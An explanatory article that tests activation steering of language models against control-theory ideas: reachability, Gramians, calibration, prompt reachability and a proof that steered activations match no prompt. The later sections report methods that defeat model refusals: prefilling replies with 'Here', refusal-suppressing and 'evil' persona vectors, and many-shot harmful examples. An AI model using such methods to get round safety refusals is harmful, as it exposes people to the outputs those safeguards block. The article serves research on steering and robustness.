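# Does runtime steering control a language model's behavior, or only nudge it?

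## What runtime steering is, and what control theory means by control

Runtime steering is a family of methods that change what a language model does by altering its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It is also called activation steering, activation engineering or representation engineering. Usually, a researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that is associated with some behavior, such as refusing requests or flattering the user, and adds a multiple of that direction while the model generates text. Finding such a direction takes little compute. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues computed one in under five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas finetuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two (*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, 2023).

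Panickssery and colleagues also write that the method allows "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior". In control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how inputs can regulate a changing system, "control" has a stricter meaning, and one can test whether a method meets it. Control theory and language model research have moved closer since about 2023, according to a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), *When control meets large language models*, and much of the recent work on steering uses terms from control theory.

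### From text to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of what happens inside the stack. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Below, "activation" means the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

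Most layers have two parts. The first, attention, moves information from the residual stream of an earlier token to that of a later one. The second, a small neural network called an MLP, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples one. It then adds the new token to the text and runs all the layers again.

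Elhage and colleagues point out that what a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. The same is true of a vector that a researcher adds. The vector can also affect later tokens through the KV cache. For each token, the model computes keys, which determine how much later tokens attend to it, and values, which are what those later tokens receive. It stores both to avoid recomputing them. If steering was on when the model processed a token, the vector influenced the keys and values in layers after the steered one, and through them it can affect every subsequent token.

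*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes this as two kinds of spread, vertical through the later layers and horizontal into future tokens. Ordinary steering adds a new push at every token while the earlier ones still have an effect, so small changes can compound into what the paper calls oversteering. The paper's own method edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, and does not intervene during generation.

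### Making a steering vector

Panickssery and colleagues start from multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behavior and one that shows its opposite. They run the model twice on each question, once with each answer letter at the end, and record the residual stream at that letter at a chosen layer $L$. The steering vector is the average difference over hundreds of such pairs:

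$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the question, $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are the two answers, and $a_L$ is the activation. With paired data, $v$ equals the difference between the two mean activations, so it is commonly called the "difference in means". The two runs differ only in the last letter, so most of what is unrelated to the behavior cancels out. At run time, the model's activation $h$ becomes $h + cv$ at every token after the user's prompt, where $c$ is the steering strength.

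In their best-known example, the behavior is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. A user proposes eating nothing but dessert. When the sycophancy vector is applied at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat with a strength of 2, the reply praises the idea, and with a strength of −2 it advises against the diet.

The projection of an activation is how far it extends along a chosen direction. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) computes it as a dot product with a direction of length one. Adding $c$ times that direction raises the projection by exactly $c$ on every prompt, which follows from arithmetic and needs no experiment. Whether the reply becomes more sycophantic depends on what all the later layers do with the altered activation, which tokens the model happens to draw, and the text already in the conversation,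 so the change in projection does not by itself establish a change in behavior.

### A control system with two clocks

Control theory describes a system by its state (what it carries forward from one step to the next), its input (what the controller may change), its dynamics (the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state) and its output (the quantity one measures and cares about). A disturbance is anything else that moves the state. Steering fits this scheme without much forcing. Skifstad and colleagues write the passage through the layers as

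$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k$$

where $z_k$ is the activation that enters layer $k$, $\phi_k$ is the layer's computation, and $u_k$ is the steering vector.

The index $k$ counts layers, though, and a user sees text, which grows token by token. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives a language model three clocks: one for layers, one for training and one for generation. Training changes the weights, so it falls outside runtime steering. The other two are nested. One tick of the generation clock contains a full run of the layer clock, and its result, the sampled token, becomes part of the next tick's starting point. The same control terms therefore pick out different things depending on which clock one has in mind:

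| | Over layers, within one token | Over tokens or turns |
|---|---|---|
| State | The activation of the current token | The text so far, with its KV cache |
| Input | The vector added at each layer | The steering vector and strength for the next token or turn |
| Dynamics | One layer's computation | A full pass through the layers, then the draw of a token |
| Output | The projection at a chosen layer, or the next-token probabilities | The measured behavior of the reply |
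| Disturbance | Differences between this prompt and the prompts behind the vector | Random sampling, new messages from the user |

Some of these assignments are a matter of choice. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) counts time in dialogue turns and mostly studies prompting, so it treats the user's messages as the input, while in steering the same messages are a disturbance. The output can likewise be any measurable property of a reply, such as its formality or length.

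Much of the recent control-theoretic work treats a model's layers as discrete time steps. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) does this while holding the activations of all earlier tokens fixed, so only the last token's activation changes. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out the spread across tokens that Belitsky and colleagues describe. Skifstad and colleagues also ignore token-by-token generation when they plan their interventions. They apply the plan afresh at each new token, and suggest that an extended version could treat the random sampling of tokens as a disturbance.

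### Reachable, controllable, calibrated, observable

A heated house illustrates the remaining terms. The reachable set is every temperature the heater can bring the house to within a given time, starting from its current temperature. The house is controllable between 18 and 22 degrees if the heater can bring it to any temperature in that range from every starting temperature under consideration. Calibration means that setting the dial to 20 degrees brings the house to 20 degrees. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for a set time whether or not someone has opened a window. A thermostat is closed-loop because it compares a thermometer reading with a setpoint, the target on the dial, and adjusts the heating according to the difference. The house is observable if the readings from its thermometers are enough to work out the temperature of every room. A single thermometer in the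 hallway may not be enough.

For a language model, the starting state is the prompt or the conversation so far. The reachable set is every output that an allowed push can produce from that prompt. The model is controllable over a stated set of outputs if allowed pushes can lead from every prompt considered to every output in the set. Cheng and colleagues argue that work on controlled generation has mostly assumed reachability, controllability from every starting state, and calibration, without checking any of them.

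The definition of controllability allows a different input for each starting state. A fixed vector at a fixed strength is the same input for every state, and requiring one input to work for all of them is a stronger condition. A model could therefore be fully controllable in the formal sense while a fixed push fails on half of its prompts, because the strength isn't adjusted for each prompt. Choosing the right strength requires a measurement, so observability matters too. Researchers can observe a transformer completely, as Farid notes, but controllers often work from a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, so many different activations share the same score.

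Ordinary steering is open-loop over both layers and tokens, but a method can close one loop and leave the other open. The controller of Skifstad and colleagues is closed-loop over layers because it computes each push from the activation at that layer during the same forward pass. It is still open-loop over tokens, since it doesn't compare the reply written so far with the desired reply. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead closes the loop over time, in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. At each timestep, the method measures the gap between the target and current values of a concept (for height, the target is twice the initial height) and adjusts its steering coefficients accordingly. Earlier work held selected neurons at a constant value, which often hurt the robot's performance on its task because the value didn't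 adjust as the environment changed.

The label "closed-loop" can also mislead. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a method built on the most common industrial feedback law. Skifstad and colleagues object that the method is effectively open-loop because it relies on signals computed in advance. The equations support this objection, because the controller's error is the difference between the average activations of two training sets. When the resulting vectors are simply added, every new prompt therefore gets the same adjustment.

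### When steering amounts to control

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish steering from control. By their definitions, steering biases a model's activations or outputs toward a desired outcome without guaranteeing success. Control ensures that the activations or outputs lie within a stated set of acceptable values, for instance that a text has at least a 0.75 probability of being positive in sentiment. Their own method intervenes only when a probe's score leaves an allowed range, and it guarantees that the score stays within that range. That guarantee would extend to the finished text only if the probe's score also tracked the text's actual attribute, an assumption they call "rather strict", and they describe the control of behavior as an open problem.

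Taken literally, this is stricter than the standard engineers use for heating a house, since no thermostat can guarantee 20 degrees with every window open. A guarantee holds for a stated range of disturbances, and that range is hard to specify for a model that must accept any sentence as a prompt. A statistical version, which specifies a set of acceptable outputs, a population of prompts, and a failure rate, seems more useful. *GenCtrl*, of which Cheng is also the first author, takes this approach, with bounds that hold at a chosen level of confidence. A method can therefore fall anywhere between merely biasing the output and provably controlling it, and five tests help to place it in that range.

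1. Reach: some allowed push has to produce the wanted output from the given prompt. If none does, no choice of strength and no feedback law will help.

2. All starting states: success on one prompt has to carry over to the others. Panickssery and colleagues added a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, to Llama 2 13B Chat at a strength of 1. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.83 without a system prompt, 0.93 with one that encouraged the behavior, and 0.59 with one that discouraged it.

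3. Calibration: the amount of behavior obtained has to match the amount requested. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies an obstacle in the method itself, since adding a fixed vector takes no account of how much of the behavior is already present. Even the direction can fail. For sycophancy in the 13B model, strengths of −1, 0 and 1 gave 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector made the sycophantic answer slightly less likely.

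4. Side effects: the push must leave the rest of the model's performance intact. Panickssery and colleagues found little change on a broad test of knowledge at the strengths they used, but larger ones degraded the quality of open-ended text, and they restricted the range for that reason. A reachable set that includes those strengths overstates what is usable.

5. Persistence: the effect has to last as the text grows. In a 20-turn test on the model Qwen3-8B, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the share of replies both fluent and on the target concept fell from 36% to 10% under the method of Panickssery and colleagues, as the model got stuck in repetition loops.

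## Which states a low-dimensional push can reach

A steering vector has as many entries as the activation it changes, but the person steering usually chooses only one number, the steering strength. For a linear system, we can calculate exactly which states this number, or one such number per layer, can produce with a few lines of algebra. A transformer's layers are not linear, but a linear approximation can describe them near any one forward pass, and the main conclusion about dimensions also holds for the full model.

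### The layers as a linear system

Take one prompt and run the model on it without steering. Let $\bar z_k$ be the last token's activation as it enters layer $k$. Now run the model again and add $u_k b$ to the output of each layer, where $b$ is the steering vector and $u_k$ is a single number, the strength at layer $k$. The activations now deviate from the unsteered run by $\delta_k = z_k - \bar z_k$. As long as the deviations are small, they approximately follow

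$$\delta_{k+1} = A_k\,\delta_k + b\,u_k$$

where $A_k$ is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives at $\bar z_k$. Control theorists call this a linear time-varying system, because the matrix changes from one step to the next. Skifstad and colleagues build their controller on a model of this type. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* uses one too, with a separate steering vector for each layer, which makes no difference to the counts below.

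The first push comes after layer 1, so $\delta_1 = 0$. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$\begin{aligned}\delta_2 &= b\,u_1\\ \delta_3 &= A_2 b\,u_1 + b\,u_2\\ \delta_4 &= A_3A_2 b\,u_1 + A_3 b\,u_2 + b\,u_3\end{aligned}$$

Each strength multiplies its own copy of $b$, and the later layers have transformed that copy. After the last layer, $L$, the activation is

$$z_{L+1} = \bar z_{L+1} + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\,b\right)u_k$$

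with the last term equal to plain $b\,u_L$. The reachable set is therefore the unsteered activation plus every combination of $L$ pushed-forward copies of $b$. If one writes these copies side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$, the rank condition follows: some choice of strengths reaches every activation if and only if the rank of $R$ equals the width of the residual stream. McGill University's *Linear Discrete-Time Systems; Reachability and Controllability* derives the condition for matrices that change at every step. When $A$ is the same throughout, $R$ has the columns $b, Ab, A^2b$ and so on, and steps beyond the dimension of the state add nothing new.

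An input can fail this test no matter how strong it is. Stanford University's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003) describes two equal masses joined by a spring and a damper, where the only input is the tension between them. This tension can move the masses apart or together, but it can't move their center of mass because it is an internal force, so the input can't reach half of the state space's dimensions.

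Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Reachability of DT LTI Systems* gives a simpler example of limited reach that is closer to the transformer case. In a two-dimensional system where $A$ is the identity matrix and $b = (1, 1)$, every push moves the state along the same diagonal, regardless of the number of steps. A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the contributions of attention and the MLP. If those parts didn't respond to $b$, pushes at every layer would have the same effect as a single push with their summed strength. Pushes along $b$ can therefore move the state off a single line only if later layers change the direction of $b$.

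Dahleh and colleagues show that moving from a state $s$ to a target $d$ is the same problem as moving from zero to $d$ minus the state $s$ would have reached without the push. A different starting activation therefore shifts the reachable set without changing its shape. But a different prompt also changes the matrices $A_k$, so the set may tilt as well as shift.

### How many dimensions the push covers

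Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. With one adjustable strength per layer, $R$ has 26 columns, so its rank is at most 26. The reachable set for a single token therefore has at most 26 dimensions, about 1.1 percent of the 2,304. Increasing the strengths can move the state further only within those dimensions.

Ordinary steering reaches an even smaller set of states. If every layer gets the same strength $c$, the sum is one fixed vector times $c$, so the reachable set is a line. Steering at one layer, as in the sycophancy example with Llama 2, also gives a line. Spanning the whole activation space of Gemma 2 2B in a single pass would require at least 89 independent steering vectors at every layer, each with its own strength.

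The controller of Skifstad and colleagues is also limited to adding a multiple of one fixed vector at each layer. Their equations allow it to add any vector, so in principle it could reach any activation in one step by adding the difference between the target and what the layer would have produced. But the control law they derive multiplies a direction computed in advance by the measured error, so feedback picks better strengths for each prompt without adding directions. The targets at all layers also depend on a single setting that the user chooses.

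The number of useful dimensions is at most 26 and may be smaller. Skifstad and colleagues sampled Jacobians from Gemma 2 2B and found that a few directions dominated each one. An early copy of $b$ passes through many such matrices, and repeated multiplication tends to turn different vectors toward the same dominant directions, so several of the 26 columns may be nearly parallel.

However, this count covers only one token. Pushes on earlier tokens also affect the current one through attention. If a method set a separate strength for every layer and every token, about ninety tokens would supply as many adjustable numbers as the activation has dimensions. But most steering methods repeat the same push at every token, so additional tokens add no adjustable numbers.

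### One number or the whole activation

A reach of 1.1 percent sounds damning, but hardly anyone who steers a model wants to set all 2,304 coordinates. They want a reply to be less sycophantic, or to refuse a request. Suppose that the output of interest is a single number $y = c^\top z_{L+1}$, such as the projection onto a direction $c$. Then the steering changes it by

$$\Delta y = \sum_{k=1}^{L} h_k u_k, \qquad h_k = c^\top A_L\cdots A_{k+1}\,b$$

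where $h_k$ is the gain of layer $k$, the change in output per unit of strength there. If even one gain differs from zero, the linear model allows any value of $y$, and a fixed push at that one layer is enough. The system can be hopelessly uncontrollable in its state and fully controllable in its output.

*Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino, 2016) gives the general test for systems with a constant $A$. If the rows of a matrix $C$ define the $p$ outputs of interest, an input can set all of them independently if and only if $CR$ has rank $p$. The same test works with the layer-dependent $R$ above. State controllability is the special case in which every coordinate is an output. Full control of the state doesn't guarantee independent control of the outputs, because no push can give different values to two outputs that measure the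 same thing.

The number $p$ is easy to underestimate because it includes outputs whose target is zero change. Someone who wants less sycophancy, for example, usually also wants the facts, tone and language of the reply to stay the same. With 26 adjustable strengths, one can generally meet at most 26 independent requirements. When there is only one strength to adjust, all the outputs change in fixed proportions. If a vector raises one score by 3 for every 1 by which it lowers another, changing the strength does not change that ratio, at least while the linear model holds. Adjusting the strength therefore cannot remove an unwanted side effect while keeping the intended effect.

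The formula also requires a linear readout. A probe's raw score is one, and the difference between two answer letters' scores in a multiple-choice test is nearly linear. But no single vector $c$ maps the last layer's activation to how sycophantic a free-form reply will be.

### What a move costs

The rank condition gives a yes or a no, with no limit on the strengths. The controllability Gramian supplies the missing information about cost. It is the matrix

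$$W = RR^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(A_L\cdots A_{k+1}b\right)\left(A_L\cdots A_{k+1}b\right)^\top$$

and when $W$ is invertible, the smallest possible sum of squared strengths that moves the state by $d$ is $d^\top W^{-1} d$. Control theorists call this sum the energy of the input. Stanford University gives a geometric reading: the states within reach of one unit of energy form an ellipsoid, long in the directions that are cheap and thin in those that are expensive. The eigenvalues of $W$ determine its shape. A zero eigenvalue means that no input moves the state in that direction, and a tiny one means that only an enormous input does. Directions that the system amplifies by itself are cheap, because a small early push grows on its own.

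A two-dimensional example shows how far reach and cost can come apart. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

and allow two steps, with inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$. The first push passes through $A$ once, so the two columns of $R$ are $Ab = (1, 0.05)$ and $b = (1, 0.1)$. They are not parallel, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. The final state is

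$$\left(u_1 + u_2,\;\; 0.05\,u_1 + 0.1\,u_2\right)$$

Moving the first coordinate by 1 without changing the second requires the inputs 2 and −1, and moving the second by 1 without changing the first requires −20 and 20. The table compares these with the smallest inputs that achieve each move when the other coordinate is free to change.

| Target | Inputs | Energy | Change in the other coordinate |
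|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate +1, second fixed | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 |
| First coordinate +1, second free | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Second coordinate +1, first fixed | −20, 20 | 800 | 0 |
| Second coordinate +1, first free | 4, 8 | 80 | 12 |

Moving the second coordinate takes a lot of energy because $b$ has only a small component in that direction and the two copies of $b$ are almost parallel. To move only the second coordinate, the inputs must cancel almost completely in the first. If the first coordinate is allowed to move, the energy falls by a factor of ten, but the first coordinate then moves by 12 while the second moves by 1.

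Now suppose the model's text becomes incoherent whenever a steering strength goes above 4 or below −4. (The limits for real models have to be found by experiment.) We can still move the first coordinate alone by up to 2, but the second alone by only 0.2. Even if the first coordinate is allowed to change too, the second can rise by at most 0.6. A target of 1 for the second coordinate passes the rank test but is out of range in practice.

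Allowing only positive strengths shrinks the reachable set again. In the example, positive inputs can only raise both coordinates, so they can't reach the first target in the table, which needs a −1. Dahleh and colleagues give a general version as an exercise. If the input must stay between 0 and 1 and $A$ has a real, nonnegative eigenvalue, every reachable state lies on one side of a plane through the origin.

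In large systems, reaching some states can take a much larger input, even when every state is reachable. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, describe a chain of $n$ nodes in which each node passes half of its value to the next and the controller acts only on the first. The chain is controllable at any length, but with ten nodes, moving the last by 1 takes an input of 512, and each additional node doubles the required input. More generally, they prove that in stable networks with symmetric connections, the worst-case energy grows exponentially if the network grows while the number of controlled nodes stays constant. They call such networks controllable but "practically uncontrollable".

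Brain models show the same pattern. *A practical guide to methodological considerations in the controllability of structural brain networks* (2019) reports that earlier work found these networks controllable from any single region, but that the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian can be so close to zero that reaching some states takes a huge input, and that this eigenvalue is difficult to compute accurately. These results are not theorems about transformers, whose Jacobians are neither constant nor symmetric, but they show why full rank, even if someone found it in a language model, would be little evidence of usable control.

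Controlling a network takes much less energy when fewer nodes have targets. In a three-node example, Klickstein and colleagues needed an energy of 382 to set all three nodes and 66.3 to set just one. In simulated networks with about half of the nodes under direct control, the worst-case energy fell exponentially as they reduced the share of nodes with a target. Steering toward a single score is the extreme case of having few targets, which is a point in its favor. But it takes less energy because everything else is left free to move, as in the second and fourth rows of the table.

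The lowest-energy schedule for shifting a single output by $\Delta y$ makes the strength at each layer proportional to that layer's gain. Its energy is $(\Delta y)^2$ divided by the sum of the squared gains. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* tested this on GPT-2-large by computing the schedule from a linear model and applying it to the real network. The output was the projection of the last token's final activation onto a concept direction, and the target shifts were 0.05 to 0.2. Spreading the push evenly over all layers generally took more energy than this schedule, often two to five times as much, and pushing only at the last layer frequently took about ten times as much.

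The algebra predicts penalties of this kind. If all $L$ layers had the same gain, a push at one layer would take $L$ times the energy (the sum of squared strengths) of an even spread with the same effect. That is an argument for steering many layers gently, though energy is only a convenient measure and may not match the damage to the text.

### What the linear model leaves out

*Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) applies the same rank test to networks that replace separate layers with a continuous flow, and notes that the test is exact for the linearized system. For the network itself, the test describes small deviations from one particular run. Skifstad and colleagues show that the linear model's error at each layer grows at most with the square of the deviation, so doubling the deviation can quadruple the error.

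The linear answer is least reliable for the targets that need the largest pushes. In the worked example, the inputs −20 and 20 leave the state only one unit from where it started, but between the two pushes the state is at (−20, −2). The calculation depends on the second push almost exactly cancelling the first, and a real layer would have to behave linearly over that whole distance.

Steering can reach fewer states in a nonlinear network than the network's linear model predicts. Transformers rescale an activation to a standard size before the attention and MLP parts read it. When the push is very strong, $b$ dominates the rest of the activation, and the rescaled vector approaches the same limit regardless of the prompt. Pushing harder then hardly changes what those parts compute. A state that the linear formula predicts at a strength of 20 may therefore be unreachable at any strength.

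Steering can also reach more states than a linear model predicts. In a linear model of a parked car, the car can roll forward and back but can't move sideways, yet drivers get into tight spaces by alternating between rolling and turning the wheels. Pushes at different layers could similarly combine to produce activations outside the flat set that the linear model describes. But the final activation for one token is still a smooth function of the 26 strengths, so the reachable set can't have more than 26 dimensions. With one fixed strength, the linear model's line becomes a curve.

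Generation changes the problem more than curvature does. The equations cover only the computation before the model samples a token. If a small push tips the choice between "Sure" and "Sorry", the next forward pass is different, and the old matrices $A_k$ no longer apply to it. Small changes in activation can therefore have large effects on the text, and a thin set of activations may still lead to very different replies. Random sampling also makes "reachable" harder to define. Unless the sampler excludes some tokens, every text has a nonzero probability with or without steering, so it is more useful to ask how far a push can shift the probabilities.

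### Gramians in real networks

Researchers have computed Gramians, or close relatives of them, for several kinds of neural network, mostly with something other than a steering vector as the input. State-space language models are the most natural case, because their design comes from control theory. These models carry a hidden state from token to token through an equation of the form $h_k = A_k h_{k-1} + B_k x_k$. A transformer has no such recurrence to read the matrices from. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) studied three versions of Mamba, a state-space model, working backward through the text to score how much each token influences all later states and outputs. The scores favored recent tokens and the middle to late layers. Time runs over tokens and the input $x_k$ is the text, so the result concerns what a prompt can do to a state-space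 model.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, computed Gramians for feedforward networks small enough to check by hand. One network has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At one chosen input value, the sensitivities of the four hidden neurons were about 0.74, −0.24, 0.46 and 0.07. The Gramian contains the squares of these values, so the most responsive neuron's entry is about a hundred times larger than the least responsive neuron's. Because the input has only one dimension, the reachable set near that operating point is a line within the four-dimensional hidden state space. Moon also found that controllability drops when neurons saturate, which fits the expectation that very strong pushes lose their effect.

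*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) estimates reachability in image classifiers from the activations that a dataset produces. It keeps only the directions that the data visits and that also affect the output. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the test suggested cutting the hidden dimensions from 1,024 to 277, and a new network of that size scored 95.45% against the original's 96.60%. "Reachable" here describes directions that ordinary inputs use, so the result doesn't show which states steering can reach. A steering vector can push activations to states that no ordinary input produces, and it can also fail to reach states that many inputs produce.

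The GPT-2 experiments come closest to a Gramian for steering. For a single output, $CWC^\top$ is one number, the sum of the squared gains, which *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* uses to plan its pushes. The paper builds a 32-dimensional linear model from the concept direction and pushed-forward copies of it. This model predicted the gains better than one that kept the concept direction but filled the other dimensions at random, as one would expect if the effects of steering stay within a small reachable subspace. This result supports the linear account for small shifts in one projection, but it doesn't show which combinations of several outputs a push can reach or how any of the shifts affect the text.

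Extending the calculation to several outputs would take little computing. Software can multiply a vector by a layer's Jacobian without writing out the full matrix, so for Gemma 2 2B one would need only the 26 columns of $R$. The 26 × 26 matrix $R^\top R$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the full Gramian. If most of them were close to zero, separate strengths for each layer would add little to a single fixed push.

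## What prompts can reach, what steering can reach, and how to measure it

Chatbot users already have a control input, the prompt, so prompting is the obvious comparison for steering. A steering vector that does no more than a well-chosen sentence is hardly worth the trouble. Two papers from 2023 were among the first to treat the prompt as an input in the sense used in control theory.

### The prompt as a control input

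In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues asked whether a user can bring a model to any state by choosing the right prompts. Random sampling can produce almost any text by luck, so they define controllability as almost certain reachability, meaning that for every meaningful sentence, some input must lead the model to it with probability close to 1 within a limited number of steps. A sentence counts as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent, so the exact wording matters little.

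Soatto and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is controllable in this sense, but only under strong assumptions. The model must be well trained, meaning that it gives only meaningful sentences a probability above some threshold. It must be attentive, meaning that every token in the prompt affects the next output. And the map from one state of the conversation to the next, treated as a map between meanings, must effectively be a bijection, so that each meaning results from exactly one other. They postulate this last condition, noting that an exhaustive search could in theory check whether different inputs lead to different outputs, but that the search space is far too large.

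Their sufficient condition for full control is demanding. With every other token in the context held fixed, each choice of the remaining token must give a different next output, and every possible output must come from some choice. Real models don't behave this way at the level of tokens, since swapping one word early in a long text usually leaves the most likely next word unchanged. The equations also let the user write every second token, which is far more influence than a chat window gives. The lasting contributions are the definitions and a precise statement of what would have to be true for prompts to control everything.

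Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured reachability instead. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token for each, and searched for a short prompt to put before the passage that would make the target the model's most likely next token. With prompts of at most 10 tokens, they could reach the token that actually came next for at least 97% of 5,000 passages. For 25 passages, they also tried each of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, and reached at least 85% of them. These figures hold for all three models tested, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. When the targets came from the whole range of likelihoods, the figure for Falcon-7b fell to 46%, although a few of the least likely tokens needed prompts of only four tokens or fewer.

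All of these percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that a target is unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a prompt can reach in a single attention layer. The layer's output at a token of the passage is a weighted average to which both the passage and the prompt contribute. The upper bound on the prompt's contribution grows in proportion to the number of prompt tokens, $k$. If the passage alone pushes the output away from the target by more than $k\gamma$, no prompt of $k$ tokens can cancel the deviation. Here $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the size of the token embeddings. They leave open whether something similar holds for a whole transformer block, with its residual stream and nonlinear parts.

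### From one token to a behavior

Getting a model to produce one chosen token is far from controlling its behavior. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so the 75 most likely are about 0.1% of it. Each prompt also came from a separate search for one passage and one target token, whereas a system prompt has to work in conversations its author never saw.

A reply has hundreds of tokens. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, each prompt gives exactly one reply. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most $V^{10}$ different replies, a tiny fraction of the $V^{100}$ possible replies of a hundred tokens. This limit matters less for a behavior such as refusing, because a huge number of different replies count as refusals. But we can't calculate a success rate on whole texts by multiplying success rates on single tokens.

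Controlling the first token of a reply can give nearly complete control over whether a model refuses, but the effect varies by model. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, forced chat models to begin their replies to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". The share of requests answered rose from 4% to 93% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 48% to 77% for Gemma 3 1B. It stayed at zero for a version of Llama 3 8B with adversarial training on its activations.

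Both 2023 papers report early results. Bhargava and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and they did not study multi-token outputs or chat. Their 97% figure is best read as evidence that short prompts have surprisingly wide reach, not as an estimate for any current system.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues mainly study the reverse question, whether some prompt could do what a steering vector does. They prove in five steps that, almost surely, no prompt can produce the same activations.

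1. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so there are only countably many prompts. At any given layer, the activations that prompts can produce are therefore a countable set of points in a continuous space.

2. A transformer whose MLPs use smooth functions such as GELU is real-analytic in its weights, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

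3. Take two prompts and steer the model on the first. Let $\tilde r$ be the steered activation, $r'$ the unsteered activation on the second prompt, $\Theta$ the weights and $v$ the steering vector. The function $g(\Theta, v) = \lVert r' - \tilde r\rVert^2$ is real-analytic, and it is zero exactly when the two activations collide.

4. With $v = 0$, $g$ compares two unsteered activations, and Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved that different prompts almost never share one. So $g$ isn't zero everywhere. If the weights and the vector come from continuous distributions, a collision has probability zero.

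5. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, and countably many events of probability zero still have a total probability of zero.

Real weights come from training, and real steering vectors come from the model itself, so neither is random in the way that step 4 requires. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues still applies to trained weights because it holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps. Mishra and colleagues repeat the argument for difference-in-means vectors, which are real-analytic functions of the weights. Setting the vector to the exact difference between two prompts' activations forces a match at one token, but the next token's activations almost surely differ.

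They tested the claim on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, with one vector that suppresses refusal and one that adds an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each. An inversion algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduced the recorded activation. It recovered every prompt from unsteered activations and failed at the first token on every steered one. When they accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

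A second experiment placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. However, its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

The theorem establishes a difference in activations, which need not mean a difference in behavior. It applies to any nonzero steering strength, so a push too weak to change a single word of the reply takes the model off the set of prompt-reachable activations just as surely as a strong one. Activations that are far apart can also produce similar behavior, as in the experiment with 64 examples, where the prompt and the vector both broke down refusal. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come to a steered activation. Their theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them,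 but they again found no matches in a model with weights rounded to four bits.

The gaps exist because text is discrete. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) treats networks as maps between continuous spaces and studies when every output has an input that produces it. If each building block has this property, the whole network does too, so the blocks can be checked separately. A user who could enter arbitrary vectors instead of tokens might therefore reach activations that no text can.

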